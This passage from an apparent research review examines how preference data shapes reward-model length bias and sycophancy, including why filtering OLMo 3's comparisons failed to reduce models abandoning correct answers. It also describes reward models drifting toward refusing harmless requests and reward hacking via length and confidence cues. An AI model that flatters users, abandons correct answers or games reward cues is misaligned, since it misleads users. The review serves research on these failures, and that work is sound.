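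The origin of these models' length bias is less clear. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that length had about the same correlation with the training labels as with people's judgments of the rewritten pairs. In those pairs, people preferred the more verbose version only 33.7% of the time, while the reward models preferred it 60.1% of the time. So the models may have learned to favor length from something other than chosen responses usually being longer, perhaps from features that often accompany length, such as lists.

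Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of rewritten pairs. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, but only 12.6% for structure, because people favored structured answers about as much as the models did.

To correct the models, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite rejected responses to exaggerate a feature. They then fine-tuned each reward model on new pairs in which the original chosen response is preferred to the rewritten one, using 1,000 pairs for length. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

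| Feature | Change in how often the model prefers the exaggerated version | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

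After the data was edited, the reward models picked the verbose version less often, but it isn't clear that they did so in the cases where people would have rejected it. The method did work for jargon and vagueness. Overall scores on RewardBench stayed about the same. The researchers didn't train a language model with the corrected reward models, so the effect on answer length is unknown.

### The evidence for attribution-guided edits

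Min and colleagues relabeled comparisons with high influence scores. Wang, Donoway and Murfet used a related score to reweight each comparison, and relabeled only the few whose weight was negative. Both edits made reward models favor long responses less, with the side effects described earlier. Neither study went on to train a language model. Bhalla and colleagues did train final models on edited data, but targeted formatting rather than length.

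Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) come closest to a full test in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*. They took about 50,000 comparisons in which the preferred response was clearly longer and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the responses at different lengths while keeping their content. They flagged a comparison as biased if most of its rewrites reversed a reward model's preference, and 47% met this criterion.

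For each flagged comparison, the researchers added the rewrites that had reversed the preference and labeled them in favor of the other response. They also added pairs of equal length in which one response had worse content. They fine-tuned a reward model on about 412,000 of these new pairs, then used it to train a 3-billion-parameter language model with PPO. The language model's answers averaged 1,118 characters, compared with 2,048 for a model trained with the original reward model. Its length-controlled win rate against Llama 2 7B, which adjusts for the judge's own length bias, was 37.2%, compared with 19.0% for the model trained with the original reward model.

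This is good evidence that changing the comparisons can shorten a finished model's answers, but weaker evidence that attribution is a good way to choose which ones to change. The flags identify comparisons on which a reward model's preference depends on length, but the model may have learned to rely on length from other comparisons. The study also doesn't test adding the same kinds of pairs for randomly chosen comparisons.

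The corrected reward model is also puzzling. On pairs where people preferred the shorter response, its accuracy rose from 25% to 49%, but guessing would do about as well. Its accuracy on RewardBench was also near chance, at 51%, and its score on ordinary chat fell from 72% to 49%. The final model may have improved mainly because it was no longer rewarded for length, rather than because the new reward model judged content well.

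### Correcting the reward instead

Developers can also reduce length bias without editing the comparisons. A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount of reward per token. ODIN, a method from 2024, trains a reward model with two outputs, one that correlates with length and one that doesn't, then discards the first. In FiMi-RM, Zhao and colleagues train a small network to predict a reward model's score from length alone, then train the reward model to be uncorrelated with that prediction. They found that reward rose steadily with length up to about 100 tokens and then leveled off, so a penalty proportional to length subtracts too much from long answers.

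They compared these methods on HH-RLHF with Qwen2.5-7B:

| Reward model | Accuracy when the chosen response is longer | Accuracy when it is shorter | Answer length after DPO (tokens) | Length-controlled win rate against the SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 254 | 58.6% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 227 | 57.7% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 244 | 58.9% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 174 | 62.2% |

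The last two columns are also relevant to data editing, because Zhao and colleagues used each reward model to relabel 8,000 comparisons and then ran DPO on the new labels. The model trained on FiMi-RM's labels gave answers 31% shorter than the model trained on the ordinary reward model's labels. The table doesn't include a model trained on the original human labels, so we can't tell from it how much relabeling would improve on them.

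Bu and colleagues directly compared a data edit with debiased reward models. After PPO, the model trained with balanced data averaged 125 tokens per answer, compared with 261 for the ordinary reward model and 198 before reinforcement learning. GPT-4o preferred the balanced model's answers in 25% of comparisons and the alternative in 45%. With ODIN, a debiased reward model, answers averaged 206 tokens, with 28% wins and 31% losses. Bu and colleagues' own method, which lets the reward for length vary with the prompt, averaged 228 tokens, with 37% wins and 28% losses. Of the three methods, the one that shortened answers least had the highest win rate. These are single runs, but they suggest that an edit shouldn't aim to remove all reward for length.

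### When one cue replaces another

Suppressing the reward for length can strengthen the effect of another cue whose reward hasn't changed. *Reward Bias Substitution* analyzes this with a simple model. Suppose the features of the starting model's answers follow a bell-shaped distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features with weights $v$. The best solution to the reinforcement learning problem then shifts the average features by

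$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\Sigma v.$$

Suppose two features, length and expressed confidence, each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.5, because longer answers tend to contain more hedging. If both have a reward weight of 1 and $\beta = 1$, each feature rises by 0.5. If a developer sets the length weight to zero, length instead falls by 0.5 and confidence rises by 1. Confidence rises more, even though its reward weight is unchanged, because the reward for length no longer lowers it.

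If the two features had been uncorrelated in the starting model's answers, the same edit would not have changed confidence. A benchmark that scores fixed responses can't distinguish these cases, because the reward model is identical in both. The paper proves more generally that the same correction to the same reward model can succeed, shift the bias to another feature or overcorrect, depending on the starting model, while every score on a fixed set of responses stays the same.

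To look for this effect in practice, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning with and without a length penalty, using four random seeds for each setting.

| | Before training | No penalty | Moderate penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
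| Accuracy on multiple choice (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

With the strong penalty, the model became more confident and more often wrong on open questions. Multiple-choice accuracy, which many developers would check first, did not show this. The loss in accuracy on open questions is a serious side effect, though the runs varied enough that the 95% interval for the loss is wide, from 29% to 52%.

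Accuracy fell by 15 points under the strong penalty, but the reason is less certain. Confidence rose by 4 points, but the researchers didn't measure whether the reward depended more on confidence after the penalty. Training without a penalty had added only 12 tokens, so the strong penalty did much more than undo a length bias, and forcing answers to be too short might have harmed accuracy in some other way. Sycophancy didn't change significantly.

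The penalty acted on the reward directly, so the experiment doesn't show that editing comparisons would have the same effect. There is some reason to expect that it would, because when Wang, Donoway and Murfet reduced the weight of comparisons that taught length bias, their reward model began to favor refusing harmless requests.

Another experiment in the paper shows that a correction can reduce length bias across all answers without reducing it among answers to the same prompt. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the average reward at each length and subtract it. On the five reward models above, this lowered the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 across all answers. Within prompts, the average size rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The within-prompt figure matters to a developer who picks the best of 64 answers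 to a prompt, because the developer compares only those 64. Fein and colleagues instead remove a length direction from the reward model's activations, which lowered the within-prompt figure to 0.04 and improved the selected answers for four of the five models. Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both papers, so the method that did better is their own.

### A fair test of attribution-guided editing

A fair test would edit the same number of comparisons under each of three selection methods: highest attribution score, random choice, and random choice among comparisons whose chosen response is longer. Attribution needs to outperform the third method, because removing almost any comparison that favors the longer response should shorten answers. The test would also include length balancing and added counterfactual pairs. Each edited dataset would go through the full training process, including reinforcement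 learning if the developer uses it, with several random seeds.

Shorter answers alone would prove little, since a length penalty can also shorten answers by any amount. The researchers should tune such a penalty on the unedited data until its answers are as short as those from the edited data, then compare the quality of the two sets of answers. Length-controlled win rates don't fully replace this comparison. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a case in which telling one model to write longer or shorter answers moved its length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%.

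The final models' answers also need checks for factual accuracy, confidence, sycophancy and needless refusals, ideally with two different starting models. The test should include prompts that call for long answers. If attribution can separate comparisons that reward padding from those that reward completeness, its advantage over balancing should be largest on those prompts. But a high score only means that a comparison teaches the model to favor length, which the router comparison also does, so someone may still have to read the flagged pairs before editing them.

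## Does editing the data reduce sycophancy, and why can a trait survive it?

For OLMo 3, removing comparisons has barely reduced sycophancy. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 pairs, ranked by the activation method that had reduced harmful compliance in OLMo 2, but the model still abandoned correct answers nearly as often as before. How often it did so changed far more when they changed which models wrote the responses. Influence scores can find sycophantic labels that researchers planted, so sycophancy may be hard to remove partly because of how it is spread over the data.

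### Which comparisons raised the rate

The rise from 12% to 32% was measured on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all 49 models in the study answered correctly when first asked. The 11 challenges dispute the answer without naming another. The last training stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, left the rate at 33%.

About half of OLMo 3's 260,000 comparisons use a method called delta learning. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that a model can improve by learning the difference between two responses, even when the chosen one is weak. Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response in this half and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one, so nobody had to judge which was better. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected responses from those written by a pool of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 comparisons are longer conversations.

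Blank and colleagues trained the SFT model on different parts of this data:

| Training after SFT | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| DPO on all comparisons | 31.6% |
| DPO on GPT-judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| DPO on delta-learning pairs only | 38.1% |
| DPO on delta-learning pairs with every label reversed | 0.6% |
| More SFT, on the chosen responses only | 21.3% |

These are the appendix figures; the main text gives 35% for the delta-learning pairs. Training the model to imitate the chosen responses produced less than half the increase that DPO did, while six other objectives that contrast good and bad responses produced at least as much as DPO. The model therefore seems to learn much of the trait from the difference between the responses.

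The comparisons can't explain all of OLMo 3's sycophancy. When the user named a specific wrong answer, the SFT model already gave in 97.5% of the time, and the DPO model gave in 96.7% of the time. Yang and colleagues scored training datasets by how closely their texts matched a sycophancy direction in OLMo 3's activations. Several SFT datasets, including one of plain summarization tasks, scored higher than a preference dataset written by the same two Qwen models.

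### Searching the data

A user can dispute an answer only in a conversation with more than one turn, and only 4% of the comparisons have more than one. A keyword search followed by a language model's review found 11 pairs in which the user corrects a fact. In these, the user typically asks for an update that an earlier response missed, and both final responses comply. None of the 11 pairs rewards giving up a correct answer.

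After this audit, Blank and colleagues ranked the pairs in two ways. The first was the activation method, and removing the 60,000 pairs it ranked highest had only a weak effect.

The other was logit-linear selection, which Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, introduced. It describes the trait as a system prompt $s$, an instruction placed before the conversation, and measures how much this instruction favors the chosen response:

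$$w=\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x,s)}{\pi(y_c\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x,s)}{\pi(y_r\mid x)}.$$

Blank and colleagues divided this score by the combined length of the two responses. They tried 12 instructions and kept one about yielding to social pressure. On a separate set of questions, that instruction raised the SFT model's rate of changing correct answers from 22.6% to 38.6%. Telling the model to be extremely sycophantic raised the rate by only 0.8 points.

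They then trained models on the 25,000 delta-learning pairs with the highest scores and on 25,000 random ones. With OLMo 3's training settings, the two groups produced equally sycophantic models. With the more aggressive settings recommended for the method, the selected pairs added less than 3 points of sycophancy. Removing the selected pairs from the full set didn't reduce sycophancy either. The method did produce a more sycophantic model when applied to Tulu 2.5, an older preference dataset, so it can work.

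In November 2026, researchers at Goodfire, the company behind the activation method, also failed to locate the trait. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the responses in OLMo 3's comparisons. They found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the pairs, and more often in the rejected response than in the chosen one.

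They also built a better sycophancy direction from paired replies in which the SFT model either apologized and switched or stood by its answer. Steering with this direction could move the sycophancy rate anywhere between 0% and 90%, but removing its 30,000 highest-ranked pairs reduced sycophancy only slightly. The parts of the training data that activated it most were mostly boilerplate, formatting and text boundaries, much as for a random direction. Steering with a direction can therefore control a trait well even when ranking by that direction fails to find the comparisons that taught the trait.

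### What removal can do to a diffuse trait

A trait is concentrated if a small set of comparisons produces most of it, and diffuse if a large part of the data carries it weakly. In the simplest diffuse case, each of $N$ pairs adds the same small push, and together they raise the trait by $R$. Removing $k$ of them then lowers it by

$$\frac{k}{N}\,R.$$

OLMo 3's sycophancy rate rose by 19 points over about 260,000 pairs. Removing 30,000 pairs should lower it by 2.2 points and removing 60,000 by 4.4, whichever pairs are removed. Undoing half the increase would require removing 130,000. In OLMo 2, by contrast, removing the top-ranked 8% of pairs cut harmful responses by 63%, about eight times the pairs' share of the data.

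Even these small reductions are probably too optimistic, because extra pairs add less and less. Blank and colleagues trained on random subsets of the delta-learning pairs:

| Pairs | 10,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers abandoned | 14.3% | 17.9% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 33.0% |

Cutting the data from 100,000 pairs to 75,000 removes only 9% of the increase in sycophancy. The paper concludes that a developer could drop more than 70% of OLMo 3's comparisons without reducing sycophancy. That follows if all the remaining pairs are delta-learning pairs. A random 75,000 from the whole dataset would include many GPT-judged pairs, which have a weaker effect.

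Real pairs won't all push equally. Let the pushes follow a bell curve with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $d$, and let a method's scores have correlation $\rho$ with the true pushes. If the effects add up, removing the top-scoring fraction $q$ of the data removes this share of the increase:

$$q+\rho\,\frac{d}{\mu}\,h,$$

where $h$ is the height of the standard bell curve at the cutoff, 0.175 for the top tenth. Suppose $d$ is four times $\mu$, so that 60% of the pairs push toward the trait and 40% push against it. With perfect scores, removing a tenth of the data would undo 80% of the increase. With scores that have a correlation of 0.1 with the truth, it would undo 17%, and with useless scores 10%.

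A filter can fail because the pairs' pushes toward the trait are nearly equal, in which case no ranking could help, or because the pushes differ and the scores don't capture the differences. The OLMo 3 results fit both explanations. Several different rankings failed, which makes the first more likely, but two of them relied on the same assumption, that a harmful pair's activations resemble the trait.

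### How weak signals add up

Aden-Ali and colleagues offer an account of how comparisons about recipes or code could change the way a model handles a dispute. It starts from an empirical regularity. Across system prompts $s$, user prompts $x$ and responses $y$, a language model's log-probabilities are approximately a product of two vectors:

$$\log\pi(y\mid x,s)\approx\phi(s)\cdot\psi(x,y).$$

Vectors with around 10,000 entries already capture much of the pattern. Writing $\phi(\varnothing)$ for the model without an instruction, the score for logit-linear selection becomes

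$$w\approx\big[\phi(s)-\phi(\varnothing)\big]\cdot\big[\psi(x,y_c)-\psi(x,y_r)\big].$$

The first bracket is the change in behavior that the instruction would cause, and the second is the direction the comparison pushes. In this picture, preference training moves $\phi(\varnothing)$ roughly along the sum of the second brackets over all pairs. Most comparisons have nothing to do with the instruction, but few have a second bracket exactly perpendicular to the first. If small positive products outweigh the negative ones across the dataset, the trained model behaves somewhat as if it had received the instruction.

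The picture has held up in a fairly demanding test. Aden-Ali and colleagues used an instruction to answer in Spanish to select English-only comparisons, and a model trained on them answered in Spanish. Such effects also carried over to models from other families. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes of the same title, explain that this requires training to move $\phi(\varnothing)$ but leave the $\psi$ vectors mostly unchanged and similar across models, an assumption they call a working hypothesis.

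This account also suggests why selection worked on Tulu 2.5 and failed on the delta-learning pairs. In a varied dataset, the average push toward yielding may be close to zero while individual pairs differ a lot, so training on the top pairs produces a trait that training on the whole dataset doesn't. If the average push is already large compared with the differences between pairs, training on a random subset produces the trait about as well as training on a selected one. Blank and colleagues give a similar explanation, though nobody has measured the push from each pair.

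### The two models behind every pair

If nearly all the delta-learning pairs push the same way, the reason may be that the same two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the responses. On the test, Qwen3-32B abandoned 13.6% of its correct answers and Qwen3-0.6B abandoned 0.6%. To see whether this gap causes the trait, Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but had other pairs of models write the responses. They used nine teacher models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families and trained 15 new models with DPO.

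They reasoned that DPO's implicit reward is a log-ratio of probabilities. If model $C$ writes every chosen response and model $R$ every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is $\log\big(p_C(y)/p_R(y)\big)$. They approximated this with the log-ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates, $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, which predicted the trained models' rates with an $R^2$ of 0.76. Because the model learns from the contrast between its teachers, it can become more sycophantic than the one that wrote the chosen responses. This would explain why the model trained on the original delta-learning pairs gave in 38% of the time, almost three times as often as Qwen3-32B.

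The same thing happened in another training pipeline. DPO on GPT-judged comparisons from the developers of Tülu 3, an older open model, lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but had the two Qwen models rewrite the responses, DPO raised the rate to 27.0%. This is strong evidence that it matters which models write the responses.

It is less clear that the teachers' sycophancy is what matters about them. The larger model in a pair was usually also the more sycophantic one. The appendix lists 16 teacher pairs, including the original, and a regression on the log-ratio of the teachers' nominal sizes fits them about as well, with an $R^2$ of roughly 0.8. Each explanation gets the direction of change right for 14 of the 16 pairs. The exceptions differ:

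| Chosen / rejected | Rate of each teacher | Trained model (12.5% before) | Fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B / Qwen3-4B | 5.3% / 6.7% | 24.5% | Size |
| Qwen3-4B / Qwen3-14B | 6.7% / 5.3% | 6.6% | Size |
| OLMo 2 32B / OLMo 2 7B | 27.1% / 46.4% | 11.9% | Sycophancy |
| OLMo 2 7B / OLMo 2 32B | 46.4% / 27.1% | 17.9% | Sycophancy |

Size could matter because some of the challenges are instructions, such as demands that the assistant correct itself, and a model that learns to follow instructions better may comply. When a user named a wrong answer, the smaller Qwen model switched 59% of the time, compared with 54% for the larger one, so its near-zero rate on the main test may mostly reflect a habit of repeating its answer until someone supplies another.

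A better-controlled experiment would use teachers of equal ability that differ in sycophancy, such as the same model with and without an instruction to stand by correct answers.

Whatever the relevant difference is, using only two authors spreads it across the whole dataset. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, prove this for any feature that should have nothing to do with quality, such as bullet points. If the chosen model uses the feature in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the rejected model in a share $p_r$, the feature alone identifies the chosen response with accuracy

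$$\frac12+\frac12\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

With shares of 70% and 30%, the accuracy is 70%, and collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't lower it. With a varied pool of models, the feature appears sometimes in the chosen response and sometimes in the rejected one, which can cancel much of the bias. Some bias remains if better models generally use the feature more.

The shortcuts are easy to find. Responses from Qwen3-32B were longer than those from Qwen3-0.6B in 81% of pairs, compared with 55% in a dataset that used many models and a judge. For mathematics questions, a simple classifier given only formatting distinguished the responses of one pair of models with an AUC of 0.83 and those of another pair with an AUC of 1.00. Curci and colleagues didn't measure sycophancy or remove the shortcuts to test their effect. Still, their results make it plausible that DPO moves a model toward the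 general character of the model that wrote the preferred responses and away from that of the model that wrote the rejected ones, including traits that the responses never display.

### When the data do reward agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes a more direct route to sycophancy. People sometimes prefer a response that agrees with a user's false belief over one that corrects it. A reward model learns this preference, and reinforcement learning amplifies it.

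For the amplification step, suppose a model agrees with a false belief in a share $p$ of its responses to a prompt, and every agreeing response gets $\delta$ more reward than every correcting one. The best solution to the reinforcement learning problem multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If $p$ is 20%, $\delta$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.1, agreement rises to 65%. A model that is confident of the facts is mostly protected, because if $p$ is only 0.1%, agreement rises to just 0.7%.

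A reward model learns whether to favor agreement from comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, agreement earns more reward on average exactly when the average log-odds of the agreeing response winning is positive. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still earn less reward on average. For example, if nine of ten comparisons favor agreement 55% to 45%, but only 5% of people choose it in the tenth, the average log-odds is −0.11 and the reward model learns to favor correction on average.

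They then measured the gap in public reward models. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses endorsing the user's wrong answer and 64 correcting it. The endorsing responses had the higher average reward on 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, the highest-reward response became more sycophantic as the number of samples grew, and on the others it became less so. Arithmetic nearly guarantees this result, but it does show that a gap measured on one model's responses predicts whether sycophancy will rise or fall in another model's.

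This explanation fails at the first step for OLMo 3. Blank and colleagues had a language model score agreement in all the comparisons without seeing which response was chosen. It found agreement in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one of the two responses endorsed a premise, that response was chosen 87.3% of the time if the premise was true but only 10.6% if it was false, so data like this should teach a model to correct mistakes.

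The two accounts can both be right about different data. Shapira and colleagues assume a reward model with no limits on what it can fit, so what it learns about one prompt has no effect on any other. But in OLMo 3, what the model learned from one kind of prompt seems to have changed its behavior on another. Shapira and colleagues' account fits better where annotators favored responses that matched the user's beliefs, as Sharma and colleagues found in HH-RLHF. In that data, a search can find comparisons responsible for the sycophancy. The same may be true of narrower forms of flattery, such as the praise for odd physics questions that OLMo 3's comparisons also reward.

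### Filtering also fails in supervised fine-tuning

Rosser and Lee found much the same with SFT data. Removing selected examples, up to a quarter of the dataset, rarely worked better than removing examples at random for any trait except refusal.

Some traits survived the editing even though they are easy to see in text. Only about 0.2% of the examples tell users that their feelings or concerns are valid, yet removing the top-ranked 10% didn't make the model say so less often. The researchers also deleted every bold marker from the training data, but the retrained model used bold text in as many answers as before.

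Most of the methods did work on risky financial advice planted among harmless conversations. Removing the half of the mixture ranked highest by a simple probe lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 18.7% to 2.7%. EK-FAC lowered it only to 12.2%, hardly better than the 13.9% from random removal. The other methods can evidently find examples that cause a trait when half the data openly shows it.

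Rosser and Lee suspect that their starting model already had most of these traits as part of an assistant persona, a bundle of habits it had picked up from assistant-style text earlier in training. SFT then only needs to bring out the persona, and almost any examples will do. Several results support this:

- Training on coding problems alone also produced politically liberal answers and "both sides" framing.
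- Making the starting model begin its reasoning with "Okay," as it often did anyway, moved most traits toward their level after SFT, though not refusal.
- Filtering worked somewhat better on a version of the model that had seen less assistant-style text.

The explanation doesn't fit every trait. SFT seemed to teach the model to validate feelings, yet filtering still failed to remove that behavior. The researchers also acknowledge that a trait spread thinly over all the examples would survive filtering. They used a small adapter and 1% of the real SFT data, and only about half of the resulting model's answers were usable as an assistant's. The measured traits therefore partly reflect how often the model acted as an assistant at all.

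The persona explanation also fits comparisons poorly. Both responses in a pair usually sound like an assistant, so whatever they share tends to cancel in the DPO gradient. OLMo 3 had also finished SFT before it saw the comparisons. Most importantly, swapping the labels reduced its rate of giving in from 12.5% to 0.6%. If any assistant text could bring out the persona, it shouldn't matter which of two assistant responses is marked as better. A modified version could still hold, in which the contrast between two teachers selects one kind of assistant over another.

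### Telling concentrated and diffuse traits apart

Three experiments distinguish the two cases:

| Experiment | Concentrated trait | Diffuse trait |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top-ranked pairs or equally many random ones | The top-ranked pairs matter much more | Little difference |
| Train only on the top-ranked pairs or equally many random ones | The top-ranked pairs teach the trait better | Little difference |
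| Train on several small random subsets of equal size | Results can vary widely | Results are similar, and the trait grows steadily with subset size |

The last experiment needs no scores. If 100 pairs account for the whole trait, a random tenth of the data contains about 10 of them, give or take 3, so the effect should vary by about 30% from one subset to the next. If 10,000 pairs account for it, the variation drops to about 3%, which would be hard to distinguish from the effect of random seeds, so the experiment can detect only a trait concentrated in very few pairs.

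The other two experiments depend on the quality of the ranking, so they need a positive control. Researchers could add a few hundred openly sycophantic pairs to the same dataset, then check whether the method finds them and whether removing them undoes their effect. If the method fails this test, a null result on the real trait would prove little, though passing would show only that the scores work on examples this obvious.

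Simply training less is also a useful baseline for any edit, because an edit that does no better hasn't isolated the trait. Fel and colleagues found that filtering reduced sycophancy only about as much as a lower learning rate would have for the same loss of what DPO was meant to teach.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) presents SALVE, a method that tests a dataset as a whole. SALVE keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a string of artificial tokens, placed where the system prompt would go, to make the model fit the data. It then prompts the model to state its system prompt in words, and builds a written prompt from the sentences that fit the data best. In a test on number sequences from a model with a hidden favorite animal, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the animal. SALVE also recovered descriptions of sycophancy from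 subsets of Tulu 2.5 that logit-linear selection had chosen to teach sycophancy. Running it on OLMo 3's delta-learning pairs could reveal whether they best fit a description of a sycophantic assistant, a more capable one or something else. It wouldn't identify which pairs to remove, but looking for specific pairs may be the wrong approach when a trait is spread across many of them.

### Changing the source

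If the trait comes from which models wrote the responses, developers can act before they have any comparisons to filter. They can test each candidate teacher for sycophancy, which takes far less work than scoring 260,000 comparisons, and Blank and colleagues recommend pairing teachers with similar rates. Because the teachers' sizes predict the outcome about as well as their sycophancy rates do, it would be sensible to train on a small batch from each candidate pair of teachers and measure the result. Blank and colleagues' scaling results suggest that 20,000 comparisons are enough to see an increase in sycophancy.

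Another option is to have many models write the responses and a judge choose between them. OLMo 3's GPT-judged pairs still raised the rate by about 9 points, compared with 26 for the delta-learning pairs, and Tülu 3's lowered it. Using many models and a judge need not hurt the trained model's abilities. When Curci and colleagues retrained a small OLMo 2 model, comparisons made this way raised its average benchmark score by 4.8 points, while comparisons from a single pair of models barely changed it. Using responses from nine models without a judge helped three of the four models they tried, though less than the judged data did.

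Reversing labels reduces sycophancy on the test but isn't a usable remedy. The model trained on fully reversed delta-learning pairs answered 39% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 58% for the model trained on the original labels, partly because a fifth of its answers contained no readable choice. It also still gave in 82% of the time when the user named a wrong answer.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, since that person may hold the false belief in the prompt. They also derive a penalty on agreeing responses, which is the smallest change to the reward that keeps reinforcement learning from increasing agreement with false beliefs. The penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement, and it doesn't remove sycophancy the model already had.

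Developers can also leave the comparisons unchanged and change how the model learns from them. Fel and colleagues added a penalty to the DPO loss that grows when the margin depends on the model's sycophancy direction. With this penalty, OLMo 3 7B stayed close to its SFT level of sycophancy and kept DPO's gains on six benchmarks. The same approach worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. The direction and the test both came from challenged multiple-choice questions, so we don't yet know whether the model also flatters less in open conversation. But the penalty worked on the same data where filtering had failed, and it didn't require knowing which comparisons caused the sycophancy.
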